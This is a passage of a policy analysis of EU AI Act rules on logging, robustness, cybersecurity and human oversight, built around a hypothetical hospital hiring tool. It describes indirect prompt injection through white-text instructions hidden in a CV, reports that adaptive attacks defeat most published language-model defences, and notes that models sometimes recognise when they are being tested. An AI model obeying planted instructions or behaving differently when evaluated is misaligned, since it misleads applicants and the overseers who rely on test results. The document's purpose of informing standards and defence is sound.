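Work on records is further along. Article 12 requires that a high-risk system "technically allow for" the automatic recording of events over its lifetime, but it specifies what to record only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. For those systems, the log must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result, according to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German association of electrical engineers VDE. For all other high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, the drafters of the standards had to decide what to log. The Commission's request for standards offered little help because it "names no log content of its own", according to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026), a close reading of the Act's rules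 on records.

The resulting draft, prEN 18229-1, begins by defining an event as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that does not occur (text hosted by iTeh Standards). Including changes that do not occur could be valuable for human review. If a recruiter is supposed to open each application before rejecting it, a system could log her failure to open one as an event. The draft's own examples relate more to machinery, such as changes in temperature readings, processor load and security status, so the provider of a hiring tool has to interpret how the definition applies to its product.

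Next come the purposes. The logs must help people to:

- identify situations in which the system may present a risk, or may have undergone a substantial modification
- monitor the system after it goes on sale, which is the provider's job
- monitor its operation, which is the deployer's job
- meet the special rules for remote biometric identification

A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. The provider of a hiring tool would therefore need to record each new model version or cut-off score so that people could tell when the tool had been substantially modified.

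The provider then decides how much traceability suits the system's purpose. It starts from the hazardous situations it has identified, meaning circumstances that expose people to a potential source of harm. Harm includes interference with fundamental rights, "irrespective of the rightsholder's awareness", so unlawful discrimination counts even if the applicant never suspects it. A table links features of the hazardous situation to additional requirements for the log. Under the first entry, if any identified situation could lead to irreversible harm, the provider must ensure that the logs last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it.

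This is a sensible way to grade the requirement, because a log that expires before anyone notices the harm is useless, but the grading depends on the provider's judgement. An applicant may see losing a job to another candidate as irreversible, while the provider may reason that she can apply elsewhere or receive compensation. Even if the provider classifies the harm as irreversible, it is unclear when the retention period should end for an applicant who never learns that the software misread her CV.

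The Act requires providers and deployers to keep logs for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Under French law, a person has five years from discovering workplace discrimination to claim damages, so a company could meet the six-month minimum and still delete the evidence well before a claim. The duty covers only logs "under their control", as *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* points out, and the same limit applies when an authority asks a provider for access.

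The European draft makes ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on logging, a normative reference for the technical side of storage, so some or all of that standard's content becomes part of the European requirements. VDE's summary of the international draft, which dates from December 2025, lists routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention as the triggers for logging. Entries must record error details (such as the failed operation, retries and fallbacks), times, components and, where privacy permits, user identities. Legally required logs need persistent storage and secure backups. Rules must determine who may read, write or delete them, and third parties get access only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage and later deletion.

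The European draft also has its own clauses on storage, protection and privacy, and one on continually reassessing which events to log. The Enquiry ran until 20 August 2026, and the draft may change before publication, which iTeh Standards lists as planned for 30 May 2027. DIN sells the full draft from €90.50.

The definition of traceability may matter more than any single clause. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* notes that the Act's provisions on high-risk documentation and records use the word only once and do not define it. A note in the draft defines it, for Article 12, as being able to reconstruct from the logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account must let an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A hiring tool that consistently undervalues career breaks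 could pass that test if the version placed on the market did the same. Deciding whether the tool treated one applicant correctly requires a more detailed log.

### What a hiring system would have to log for one applicant

In a hypothetical case, a hospital recruiting a billing clerk rents a screening tool from a provider. The tool sends each CV to another company's language model, which extracts the applicant's work history. The tool scores that history from 0 to 100 and proposes rejecting anyone below 60. A recruiter confirms or overrides each proposal. One applicant's CV has two columns, and the language model misses a job she held for three years. She scores 54, and the recruiter confirms the rejection after eight seconds.

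Neither the Act nor the draft lists the log fields for this case. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026) describes software that finds gaps in compliance by checking each log entry for a system identifier, a time, a reference to the input, the output, an operator identifier and risk flags.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) adds questions specific to hiring tools, including whether the log covers the model version, the stage of the process and any calls to outside models. These questions and the triggers in ISO/IEC 24970 suggest the following record.

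| Event | What the log would hold | What an investigator could establish |
|---|---|---|
| The application arrives | Time, application number, reference to the stored CV | Which documents the tool had |
| The outside model extracts the work history | The request, the text returned, the model's name and version, any errors or retries | That the model missed a job |
| The tool calculates a score | Tool version, extracted history, job criteria, score of 54, cut-off of 60 | Whether the missing job changed the result |
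| The tool proposes a rejection | The screen shown to the recruiter, with any warning or explanation | What the recruiter could have noticed |
| The recruiter confirms it | Recruiter's identifier, times, whether she opened the CV, her decision and any reason | Whether a review took place |
| The provider later changes the tool | Date, new version, new criteria or cut-off | Whether the same CV would now get a different score |

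With this record, an investigator could restore the missing job and rerun the same version. If the score came out at 71, the extraction error decided the case. Without the entry for the outside model, the log would show only a work history and a score that followed correctly from it. The reference to the CV is useless if the hospital deletes the file when it fills the post, so the log and the file need the same retention period.

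The recruiter's log entry is the one most likely to be missing. Article 12 requires logs to identify human verifiers only for remote biometric identification. The international draft lists human intervention as a trigger for logging, but a provider might take "intervention" to mean overrides alone. The hospital could then count the proposals the recruiter overrode but not those she confirmed, so it could not calculate how often she disagreed with the tool. A standard could close this gap with little extra work by requiring an entry for every review, whatever its outcome. Even then, a time of eight seconds only suggests that the review was hasty, and someone would have to test the recruiter to learn whether she would have caught the error with more time.

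Three organizations may hold parts of this record. The hospital has the recruiter's decision, the provider has the score, and the language-model company has its own account of the extraction. The language-model company is neither provider nor deployer of the hiring tool, so the six-month rule does not apply to its logs, and the provider would benefit from saving its own copy of the request and the reply. Tools that pass work between several AI agents will create more of these handovers. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* finds that the Act's provisions on high-risk documentation and records never use the words "agent" or "orchestration". The smallest unit to which the Act attributes a failure is a whole system.

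### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The provider of the hiring tool can document the outside language model only as well as its developer allows. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures how much such developers disclose. It scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 on the resources that went into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 on the model itself and 36 on its use and effects. The researchers asked 23 companies for reports. Seven of the 13 scored companies supplied one, and the researchers compiled the information on the other six themselves, with some help from an AI agent whose findings they checked by hand.

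The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's three editions, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, and how people use the models and what effects that use has. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported results on. This matters to anyone who relies on those results, because a model may do well on questions it saw in training. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary of its findings, reports that six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, scored zero on basic information about their models.

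The average had been 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023, but the scores aren't directly comparable across years. The researchers used only public information in 2023, let companies submit new disclosures in 2024, and changed the indicators in 2025, making several of them stricter, which accounts for some of the 17-point fall. Individual companies provide better evidence of declining disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell from 74% to 30%, though the researchers had approached a different set of companies. All nine companies scored in both years prepared their own reports in 2024, and seven did so again in 2025.

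The Index can show whether a company has published a given piece of information, and its indicators are specific enough for someone else to repeat the scoring. It does not measure legal compliance. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give certain documentation to companies that build on them, but developers can do this privately without gaining a point. A high score also does not show that the information is useful. Each indicator counts equally, so disclosing water consumption adds as much to the score as disclosing the overlap between training and test data. The hospital's provider would care far more about the overlap, and probably even more about whether the developer announces version changes.

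### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tools each year for racial and gender bias, to publish the results and to notify candidates. The main statistic is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool advances 30 of every 100 men and 21 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.7. As a rule of thumb, US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and still comply.

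In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for audit reports and notices that a job seeker could find. The students found reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs do, so the study's design can't show that 95% of employers were breaking the law. An employer with no report may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may be ignoring the law. An outside observer can't tell these cases apart, and the title of *Null Compliance* refers to this condition. The study does show that the law produced very little that a job seeker could see, and that letting a company judge whether a disclosure rule applies to it can make the rule nearly impossible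 to check.

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every public audit they could find between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116 and describe extensive difficulty in identifying them. Their count is higher than the students' 18 because they searched for audits wherever these appeared, while the students checked a fixed list of employers. But their count can't be used to calculate a compliance rate, since nobody knows how many audits should have been published.

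The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, then examined the city department that enforces the law. The audit, published in December 2025, found incomplete documentation and few proactive checks, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's reviews. The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential cases, according to RiskTemplate's compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

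Two groups of officials thus applied the same law to the same companies and reached very different counts. The 17 instances of potential non-compliance are good evidence that the department's checks missed things, but they don't establish that 17 employers broke the law, and 32 companies are too few to estimate a rate for the city. According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100percentbronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits. Enforcement was relying on the disclosures it was supposed to secure. An inspector with access to an employer's logs could look for violations there even if the employer had disclosed nothing, which is an argument for treating records and public notices as separate requirements. Timko and Schmidt report that the department has accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

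Better enforcement would put more audits online, but that may do little for applicants. Researchers from Cornell University, the Data & Society Research Institute and Consumer Reports studied how job seekers fared in the law's first months and concluded that they can't be expected to find or use the notices and audits, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. Even an applicant who found an audit would learn only how often a tool selects people from broad groups. The rejected billing clerk could read that women's impact ratio was 0.95, but she would not learn that the software had skipped three years of her work history.

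## Robustness, accuracy and security: what can be proved and what can only be tested

The screening tool that missed three years of work history on the billing clerk's two-column CV may have read thousands of other CVs correctly. If the provider had tested it mostly on one-column CVs, it could have reported high accuracy in good faith, but the hospital could have learned nothing about her application from that figure.

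Article 15 of the AI Act, which is meant to cover such failures, requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout its lifecycle (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). A provider can sometimes prove mathematically that a certain failure cannot happen. More often it can only test the system and report the results, which don't establish how the system will behave on untested inputs.

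### Three properties that can come apart

Article 15 leaves its three main terms undefined, so the definitions must come from standards bodies. Accuracy, the most familiar, concerns how often a system's outputs are right, or how close they come. ISO/IEC (2025), a draft on testing neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting many internal numbers), defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance "under any circumstances". For cybersecurity, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* borrows from the Act's preamble and refers to resilience against malicious third parties who exploit a system's vulnerabilities.

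The hospital's tool might extract work histories correctly from 98% of one-column CVs but only 60% of two-column ones, which would make it accurate on the usual layout but not robust. Once the provider fixes the layout problem, the tool is accurate and robust, but it is still insecure because an applicant can raise her score by hiding an instruction to the language model in white text. A rival product takes employment dates from a tax register and rejects anyone with a gap of more than six months. It is robust and secure, since CV layout doesn't affect it and applicants can't tamper with it, but it is inaccurate because it rejects many people who could do the job.

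The border between robustness and cybersecurity is less clear than these cases suggest. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make the system get it wrong. ISO/IEC counts resistance to such inputs as part of robustness, whereas the European Commission's *Article 15* page lists them among cyber-attacks. A provider could run one test for both, but would have to read the result differently. A misreading that happens by chance once in a million CVs may be tolerable, but if an applicant can find it and reproduce it at will, that rate no longer describes the risk. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in the provisions on both properties, which they say earlier work had largely neglected.

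### Three families of assessment

The ISO/IEC 24029 series deals with the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from ISO/IEC (2021), sorts the methods into three families:

- Statistical methods measure performance on a dataset and check whether it reaches a target.
- Formal methods use mathematical proof to establish that a property holds for every input in a defined range.
- Empirical methods, such as field trials, rely on observation and expert judgement.

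The hospital could field-test the screening tool by running it alongside ordinary recruitment for three months and asking experienced recruiters to judge the results. Recruiters elsewhere might judge them differently. ISO/IEC accepts that empirical results are not always reproducible and recommends combining them with statistical ones. But a trial can reveal problems that nobody thought to include in a dataset, such as applicants who send photographs of paper CVs.

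Part 1 also sets out a workflow in which evaluators state the goals and metrics, plan and run the tests, analyse and interpret the results, and decide whether the system is robust enough. If it fails, they return to an earlier step and may add goals, change the metrics or plan new tests. This is sensible during development but risky in a conformity assessment, because a provider could keep adjusting the test until the system passes.

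### A proof about a simple credit score

A formal method needs an exact description of both the system and the property to be checked. For example, a lender might score applicants by the formula 2a − b, where a measures income and b measures debt, and approve anyone who scores above 0.5. An applicant with a = 0.6 and b = 0.3 scores 0.9. The lender wants to know whether small errors in her data could lead it to reject her.

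If each number may be wrong by up to 0.1, then a lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and b between 0.2 and 0.4. The worst case combines the lowest income with the highest debt:

2 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6

The best case is 2 × 0.7 − 0.2 = 1.2, so her score stays between 0.6 and 1.2 and approval is guaranteed. The proof covers all of the infinitely many combinations of a and b within their limits, which no amount of testing could do.

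With errors of up to 0.2, her score could fall to 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3, so she could be refused. The values a = 0.4 and b = 0.5 are a counterexample to the claim that her approval is safe. In general, errors of size r can lower the score by at most 3r, so the approval holds if r is below about 0.133.

In Part 2, the standard on formal methods, ISO/IEC (2023) calls this property stability and allows for both kinds of question, whether the output is stable within a given range and how large the stable range is. The companion property, sensitivity, is the extent to which outputs vary when inputs change. (A note to that definition states that a more sensitive network is less likely to respond to informative changes, which is presumably a slip.)

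Even in this simple case, the proof is local, meaning it covers only one applicant. Someone with a = 0.4 and b = 0.2 scores 0.6, and errors of 0.1 could bring her down to 0.3. The proof also doesn't show that the formula is any good at predicting who will repay.

A global proof would cover every possible applicant. For this formula, the lender can easily prove that errors of 0.1 can never deny a loan to anyone who scores above 0.8. But the lender could not prove that every decision is stable, because applicants can always fall close to the cut-off. A standard that required every decision to be stable would in effect require a system to give everyone the same answer. Drafters therefore have to specify which decisions should withstand which errors, and that is partly a question about people's interests.

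### Why proofs are hard to scale

A neural network consists of many small units, each of which combines numbers from earlier ones. A common type of unit passes on its result if it is positive and passes on zero otherwise. An exact proof may have to consider both cases for every unit where either is possible, which gives about a billion combinations for thirty such units and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for three hundred. Good solvers can rule out most combinations without examining them individually, but they still fail on large networks.

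The alternative is to calculate an approximate range for each unit, which is faster but loses information. Suppose the lender's program computes the same score in two steps, u = a + b and v = a − 2b, and then adds them. With errors of up to 0.1 in a and b, u lies between 0.7 and 1.1, and v between −0.3 and 0.3. Adding the two ranges gives a score between 0.4 and 1.4. The lower end is below 0.5, so the method can't confirm the approval, even though the true minimum is 0.6. The 0.4 comes from using b = 0.2 in the first step and b = 0.4 in the second, but b can't have both values at once. ISO/IEC lists an inconclusive result like this as a third outcome, alongside proof and counterexample. In a network with dozens of layers, the range can widen unnecessarily at each layer until it is too wide to be useful.

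With language models, it is also hard to specify what to prove. For a photograph of a car, a provider can try to prove that the system still recognises the car after any rotation of up to five degrees. There is no equally precise way to define all the CVs that mean the same as a given CV. Even a small edit, such as adding the word "not", can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

ISO/IEC acknowledges that formal methods can scale poorly but maintains that they apply to all types of neural network. That may be true in principle, but in practice a provider might prove something useful about a small component, such as the part that turns a work history into a score, and not about the large language model that reads the CV. Even then, the proof might not apply to the installed product. ISO/IEC warns that moving a network to different hardware can change its numerical precision and affect its robustness.

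### What 300 clean tests show

Most providers will therefore depend on statistics. Suppose a tester gives the screening tool 300 randomly chosen CVs and it reads them all correctly. If the tool's true failure rate were 1%, it would have a 99% chance of passing each test, and its chance of passing all 300 would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

That is just under 5%, and a higher failure rate would make a clean run even less likely. The tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no more than about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper bound after a clean run is three divided by the number of tests, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests. With a bound of 1%, the system could still misread 100 CVs among 10,000 applicants.

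The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If the 300 files are 100 CVs, each in three fonts, a tool that can read one version can probably read the others. The 300 tests then provide little more evidence than 100 independent tests would, and the bound rises to about 3%.

Repeated attempts also undermine the result. A tool that fails on 1% of CVs has a 4.9% chance of getting through a set of 300 with no failures. If the provider tries 20 fresh sets of 300, the chance that at least one shows no failures is about 63%. A standard could address this fairly easily by requiring the provider to declare the test in advance and report every attempt.

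Part 3 of the series covers statistical methods. ISO/IEC lists it as a draft on which voting has closed. One method compares a system's performance under normal and altered conditions, such as on clean and blurred scans. An organisation using this method sets a limit for the drop in performance beforehand, and the system counts as robust if the drop stays below it.

This rule can favour the tool that performs worse. Suppose tool A reads 95% of clean scans and 88% of blurred ones, while tool B reads 70% and 68%. If the limit on the drop is five percentage points, B counts as robust and A does not, although A is much better under both conditions. The rule therefore also needs a minimum level of performance.

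Another method in the draft applies a specific change, such as swapping neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors, and counts how often the output changes. Testers can do this without knowing the correct answer for each file. More elaborate methods search for rare failures and estimate their probability. ISO/IEC describes these methods as "not sound", in the technical sense that they can find counterexamples but can't guarantee that none remain.

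### When conditions change

All these results concern inputs like those in the test. Distribution shift occurs when the data a system receives in use differ statistically from the data the developer trained or tested it on. ISO/IEC gives the example of a speech recogniser built for German as spoken in Germany but used by Austrian speakers. It also notes that performance can change when the same kinds of speakers appear in different proportions.

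This can happen with the credit-scoring system discussed earlier, which wrongly refused 40% of creditworthy newcomers and 10% of other creditworthy applicants, or 13% overall. If the number of newcomers among the 9,000 creditworthy people rises from 1,000 to 3,000, the overall rate will rise to 20%, even though the system and its error rate for each group are unchanged. A lender that had measured the groups separately could have predicted the increase, but the overall rate alone would not have been enough.

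A change in what the inputs mean is harder to prepare for. In a recession, many reliable people miss a payment because they have briefly lost their jobs, so a missed payment may become a weaker sign of future default. Reweighting the old test data would not reveal this. The lender has to see whether new loans are repaid, which can take years, and it never learns whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid.

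The draft of Part 3 requires organisations to regularly collect data from actual use and check them against the original thresholds. Each organisation chooses how often, based on its own risk assessment. Such checks are necessary, but they can only detect a shift that has already begun to affect people.

### Who sets the pass mark

European standards could in theory replace the Act's "appropriate level" with numbers, but the drafts on accuracy and robustness are far from finished. The two subjects once shared Part 2 of the AI trustworthiness framework, which now covers transparency. DIN lists accuracy as a new Part 4 and robustness as Part 5, both with a start date of 4 August 2026. StandICT.eu, an EU-funded standardisation project, gives a scope for Part 4 that lists terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for any sector, but not thresholds.

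According to DIN's dates, Part 2 will have taken 16 months from project start to draft edition. At that pace, Parts 4 and 5 would reach the same stage in December 2027, the month Article 15 starts to apply to hiring and credit systems. The drafters may be quicker if they can reuse text from the combined version. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has published a non-binding guide to robustness for providers to use until the standards are available. The guide refers providers to Part 2 under its old title.

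| Document | Stage | What it covers | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-4 | Project began August 2026 | Accuracy, all sectors | None published |
| prEN 18229-5 | Project began August 2026 | Robustness | None published |
| prEN 18281 | Enquiry since March 2026 | Metrics for computer vision | Typical values, for information |
| prEN 18282 | Enquiry since May 2026 | Attacks specific to AI | Has a clause on acceptance criteria |
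| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Draft, voting closed | Statistical tests of neural networks | The organisation sets it before the test |

The most concrete draft is CEN's *prEN 18281* on computer vision, which is expected to be published in March 2027. It defines about forty metrics and explains how to calculate them reproducibly. One of them, detection accuracy, is the number of objects found divided by the sum of objects found, objects missed and false detections. An object counts as found if the box the system draws around it overlaps enough with the true box.

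The score depends heavily on how much overlap counts as a match. If a system draws 100 boxes around 100 pedestrians, perhaps 90 match at a required overlap of 0.5, which CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18281* (2026) mentions as typical. That leaves 10 missed pedestrians and 10 false detections, for a score of 90/110, or 0.82. At a required overlap of 0.75, only 70 might match, and the score falls to 70/130, or 0.54. A common definition lets buyers compare two products, but it doesn't tell them whether 0.82 is good enough for a car. The draft also describes the metrics as "point-in-time measurements" that don't by themselves guarantee stable performance in use.

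The other drafts also let the provider set the number. *AI Risk Management*, the Greek standards body ELOT's entry for prEN 18228, says the draft requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk. The Joint Research Centre expects standards to govern how providers choose metrics and test conditions for robustness, as it does for accuracy.

ISO/IEC requires organisations to fix thresholds before the assessment and justify them in writing. But an organisation that has not set a threshold initially may set one during development, "considering a baseline performance evaluation". It can therefore measure the system first and choose a threshold it already knows the system will meet. An assessor should ask for evidence of when the organisation chose the threshold and what it knew at the time.

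### Attacks and the limits of defences

The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, has a planned publication date of January 2027. It covers five kinds of problem:

- data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the data that train the system
- model poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the model itself or with ready-made components
- model evasion, which includes adversarial examples
- confidentiality attacks, which extract private training data or copy the model
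- model flaws, meaning exploitable weaknesses in the model's design or implementation

For each kind, the provider considers measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the problem. The draft also defines "indirect prompt injection", in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the system will later process, as in the white-text CV.

Much of this vocabulary also appears in NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a voluntary reference that classifies attacks and mitigations but sets no pass mark. It sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things. The attacker's knowledge matters for testing because a tool may withstand applicants who can only submit CVs but fail against someone who has a copy of the model. The European draft has a clause on assumptions about what the attacker knows.

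ETSI, the European standards organisation for telecommunications, has published the standard EN 304 223. According to Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems*, it sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI systems from design to end of life. Following the standard may well improve a provider's security, but it brings no presumption of conformity because the Commission did not request the standard under the AI Act.

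According to its scope, prEN 18282 provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a security measure achieves its goal. Only buyers of the draft can read the clause on acceptance criteria, but it is unlikely to contain detailed limits for every sector, because the table of contents places it on the same page as the clause on red-team testing, in which testers play the attacker, and the start of the chapter on documentation. In the introduction, CEN-CENELEC allows providers to substitute other measures when a technique is not reasonably attainable, provided they justify the choice. It also states that the document does not guarantee protection against all attacks.

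A defence that stops the attacks its designers tried often fails against an attacker who has studied it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 published defences for language models, most of which had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. If a standard let providers test only against a fixed list of known attacks, passing would therefore be weak evidence of security.

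Because defences inside a model are unreliable, the Joint Research Centre wants security objectives to apply mainly to the whole system. The hospital's provider could let the language model extract only dates and job titles, and leave the scoring to a separate, ordinary program. A hidden instruction might still falsify a work history, but it could not directly give the CV full marks. The provider could also compare the text in the file with the text visible on the page, and flag any CV where they differ.

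### How far test results carry over to use

A system can do well in tests and badly in use even when nobody attacks it. Bean and colleagues gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK and asked them to identify possible conditions and decide what to do (*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, 2025). The language models, tested alone, identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was no better than a control group without them. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may do better. But testing any model alone would miss this kind of failure, because it arises when someone leaves out a symptom or misunderstands the answer.

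Recent models are also difficult to test because they can sometimes tell a test from real use. Developers and outside evaluators have widely reported that models sometimes write that they suspect they are being tested.

When a model's output states a suspicion that it is being tested, the model might still have behaved the same way in real use, but evaluators can no longer assume so. The bound of 1% after 300 clean tests applies only to conditions like those tested, and if a model can distinguish tests from use, those conditions differ from real use. Running 3,000 tests of the same kind would tighten the bound only for recognisable tests. Volkswagen deliberately created a similar problem with diesel-car software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them.

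A credit scorecard with a dozen factors can't detect that it is being tested, so standards for simpler systems need not wait for this problem to be solved. For a tool built on a recent language model, the provider could build its tests from logged real cases so that they seem less artificial. It could also check a random sample of live decisions, which measures behaviour in use directly, but only after those decisions have begun to affect people.

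ISO/IEC also accepts that a provider can achieve robustness by organisational means, where the system detects an unusual input and hands control to an operator. For the two-column CV, the tool would flag the layout and pass the application to the recruiter. The statistical assessment can then be limited to measuring how reliably the tool flags such files, without testing whether the recruiter reads them any better.

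## Human oversight: what laws and standards require, and when review reduces errors

If the hospital's screening tool flags every two-column CV for the recruiter to review, the provider is relying on the recruiter to make up for a problem in the software. Whether the billing clerk gets an interview then depends on what the recruiter does with her CV.

Lawmakers rely on people in this way partly because a system that passes all its tests can still make errors, and some wrong decisions are hard to undo. The hospital can reconsider a rejected applicant until it fills the post, but after that it can offer her little more than an apology.

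People also want someone to answer for a decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on two conditions that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed for autonomous weapons: the system must respond to human reasons, and people must be able to trace its behaviour to someone who understood it and could influence it. An investigator could easily trace the clerk's rejection to the recruiter who confirmed it after eight seconds, but the recruiter hardly understood what she was confirming, because she didn't know that the software had skipped a job.

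The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, warns organisations in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) against making scapegoats of human reviewers. It compares reviewers to pilots who get the blame for poor training or cockpit design, and also warns against using them as an excuse to deploy a defective system.

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

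The EU AI Act's *Article 14 Human Oversight* has five paragraphs, whose wording has not changed since adoption. The first requires providers to design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can "effectively" oversee it during use.

Under the second paragraph, the aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in normal use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse, particularly risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements.

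Under the third, oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The hiring tool's provider could build a screen that shows the CV beside the extracted work history. It could also instruct the hospital to limit how many applications each recruiter reviews in a day.

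The fourth paragraph lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The Act doesn't prescribe tests for these abilities, but an assessor could devise some.

| Article 14(4) | What the overseer must be able to do | A possible test for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice anomalies | Ask recruiters which CV layouts the tool tends to misread |
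| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the output | Plant wrong rejections and count how many the recruiters catch |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Ask recruiters what a score of 54 does and doesn't mean |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Override a rejection and check that the applicant stays in the running |
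| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Press stop during a batch and check that no more rejections go out |

AESIA (2025) gives some official support for the planted errors in row (b). Its non-binding guide to human oversight recommends that providers include a "forced error mode" to test users' judgement and check whether they trust the system too much.

The fifth paragraph bars deployers of remote biometric identification systems from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, all areas where a false match can do great harm.

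Commentators disagree about whether Article 14 requires anyone to be present. AESIA says a human must be present at some point in the process. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) argues that the article requires only that a person be able to override the system. The wording favours the second reading, since the fourth paragraph lists what a person must be able to do, and only the fifth requires someone to approve a decision before it goes ahead.

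*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that a person who supervises from outside the decision process can protect people better than one who has to take part in it. For example, a recruiter who must approve 400 rejections a day may well prevent fewer mistakes than a colleague who receives only 20 doubtful files and has time to read them. The paper defines an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor the system and intervene so as to substantially reduce its risks. It acknowledges that there is no agreed measure of "safe enough" from which to derive a threshold for effectiveness.

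### Who is responsible for automation bias

Article 14 governs the provider, while Article 26 governs the deployer, here the hospital. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. It must ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative, and must suspend use of the system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) calls these operational duties, in contrast to the provider's duties on design and information. Article 26 sets no minimum time per application and lets the hospital organise its own staff.

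Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this division of duties between provider and deployer doesn't match the causes of automation bias. The provider controls the interface and the instructions. But psychologists have also linked the bias to tiredness, workload, training, the social environment and whether people have to account for their decisions, and the deployer has far more influence over most of these. Yet the Act, which names no other cognitive bias, mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties.

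The duty also only requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat it as a duty to notify, which they could meet with a warning in the manual. Even a recruiter who is fully aware of automation bias may confirm every rejection when tired and faced with 400 files.

Laux and Ruschemeier think a stricter reading is possible. They argue that because Article 14 requires "effective" oversight, a provider must assess whether its awareness measures work. They also interpret Article 26 as requiring a deployer to address the causes of automation bias within its control. This interpretation is less certain because Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias, and the lawmakers could have included it. But a hospital that gives recruiters eight seconds per file is probably not giving them the "necessary support" that Article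 26 requires.

Enforcement would be difficult on either reading. One wrong confirmation doesn't prove automation bias, because a careful recruiter can also make a mistake. To prove it, an authority would usually need many decisions and would have to know which were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a provider that declares a hiring tool fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. Ten men and ten women apply, and the tool selects four men and three women. The ratio is 75%, so the tool fails the provider's test, but a recruiter might reasonably see no unfairness in a difference of one person. If she accepts the result, it's unclear whether she has made an error, let alone one caused by automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that, for now, courts will have to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine evidence such as the time stamps on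 decisions.

Planting errors would solve part of this problem. If the provider deletes one job from each of 50 extracted work histories, it knows which 50 are wrong, and 50 cases are enough to reveal a pattern. This works for factual mistakes like the clerk's missing job, but it can't show whether a recruiter was right to accept the 75% ratio.

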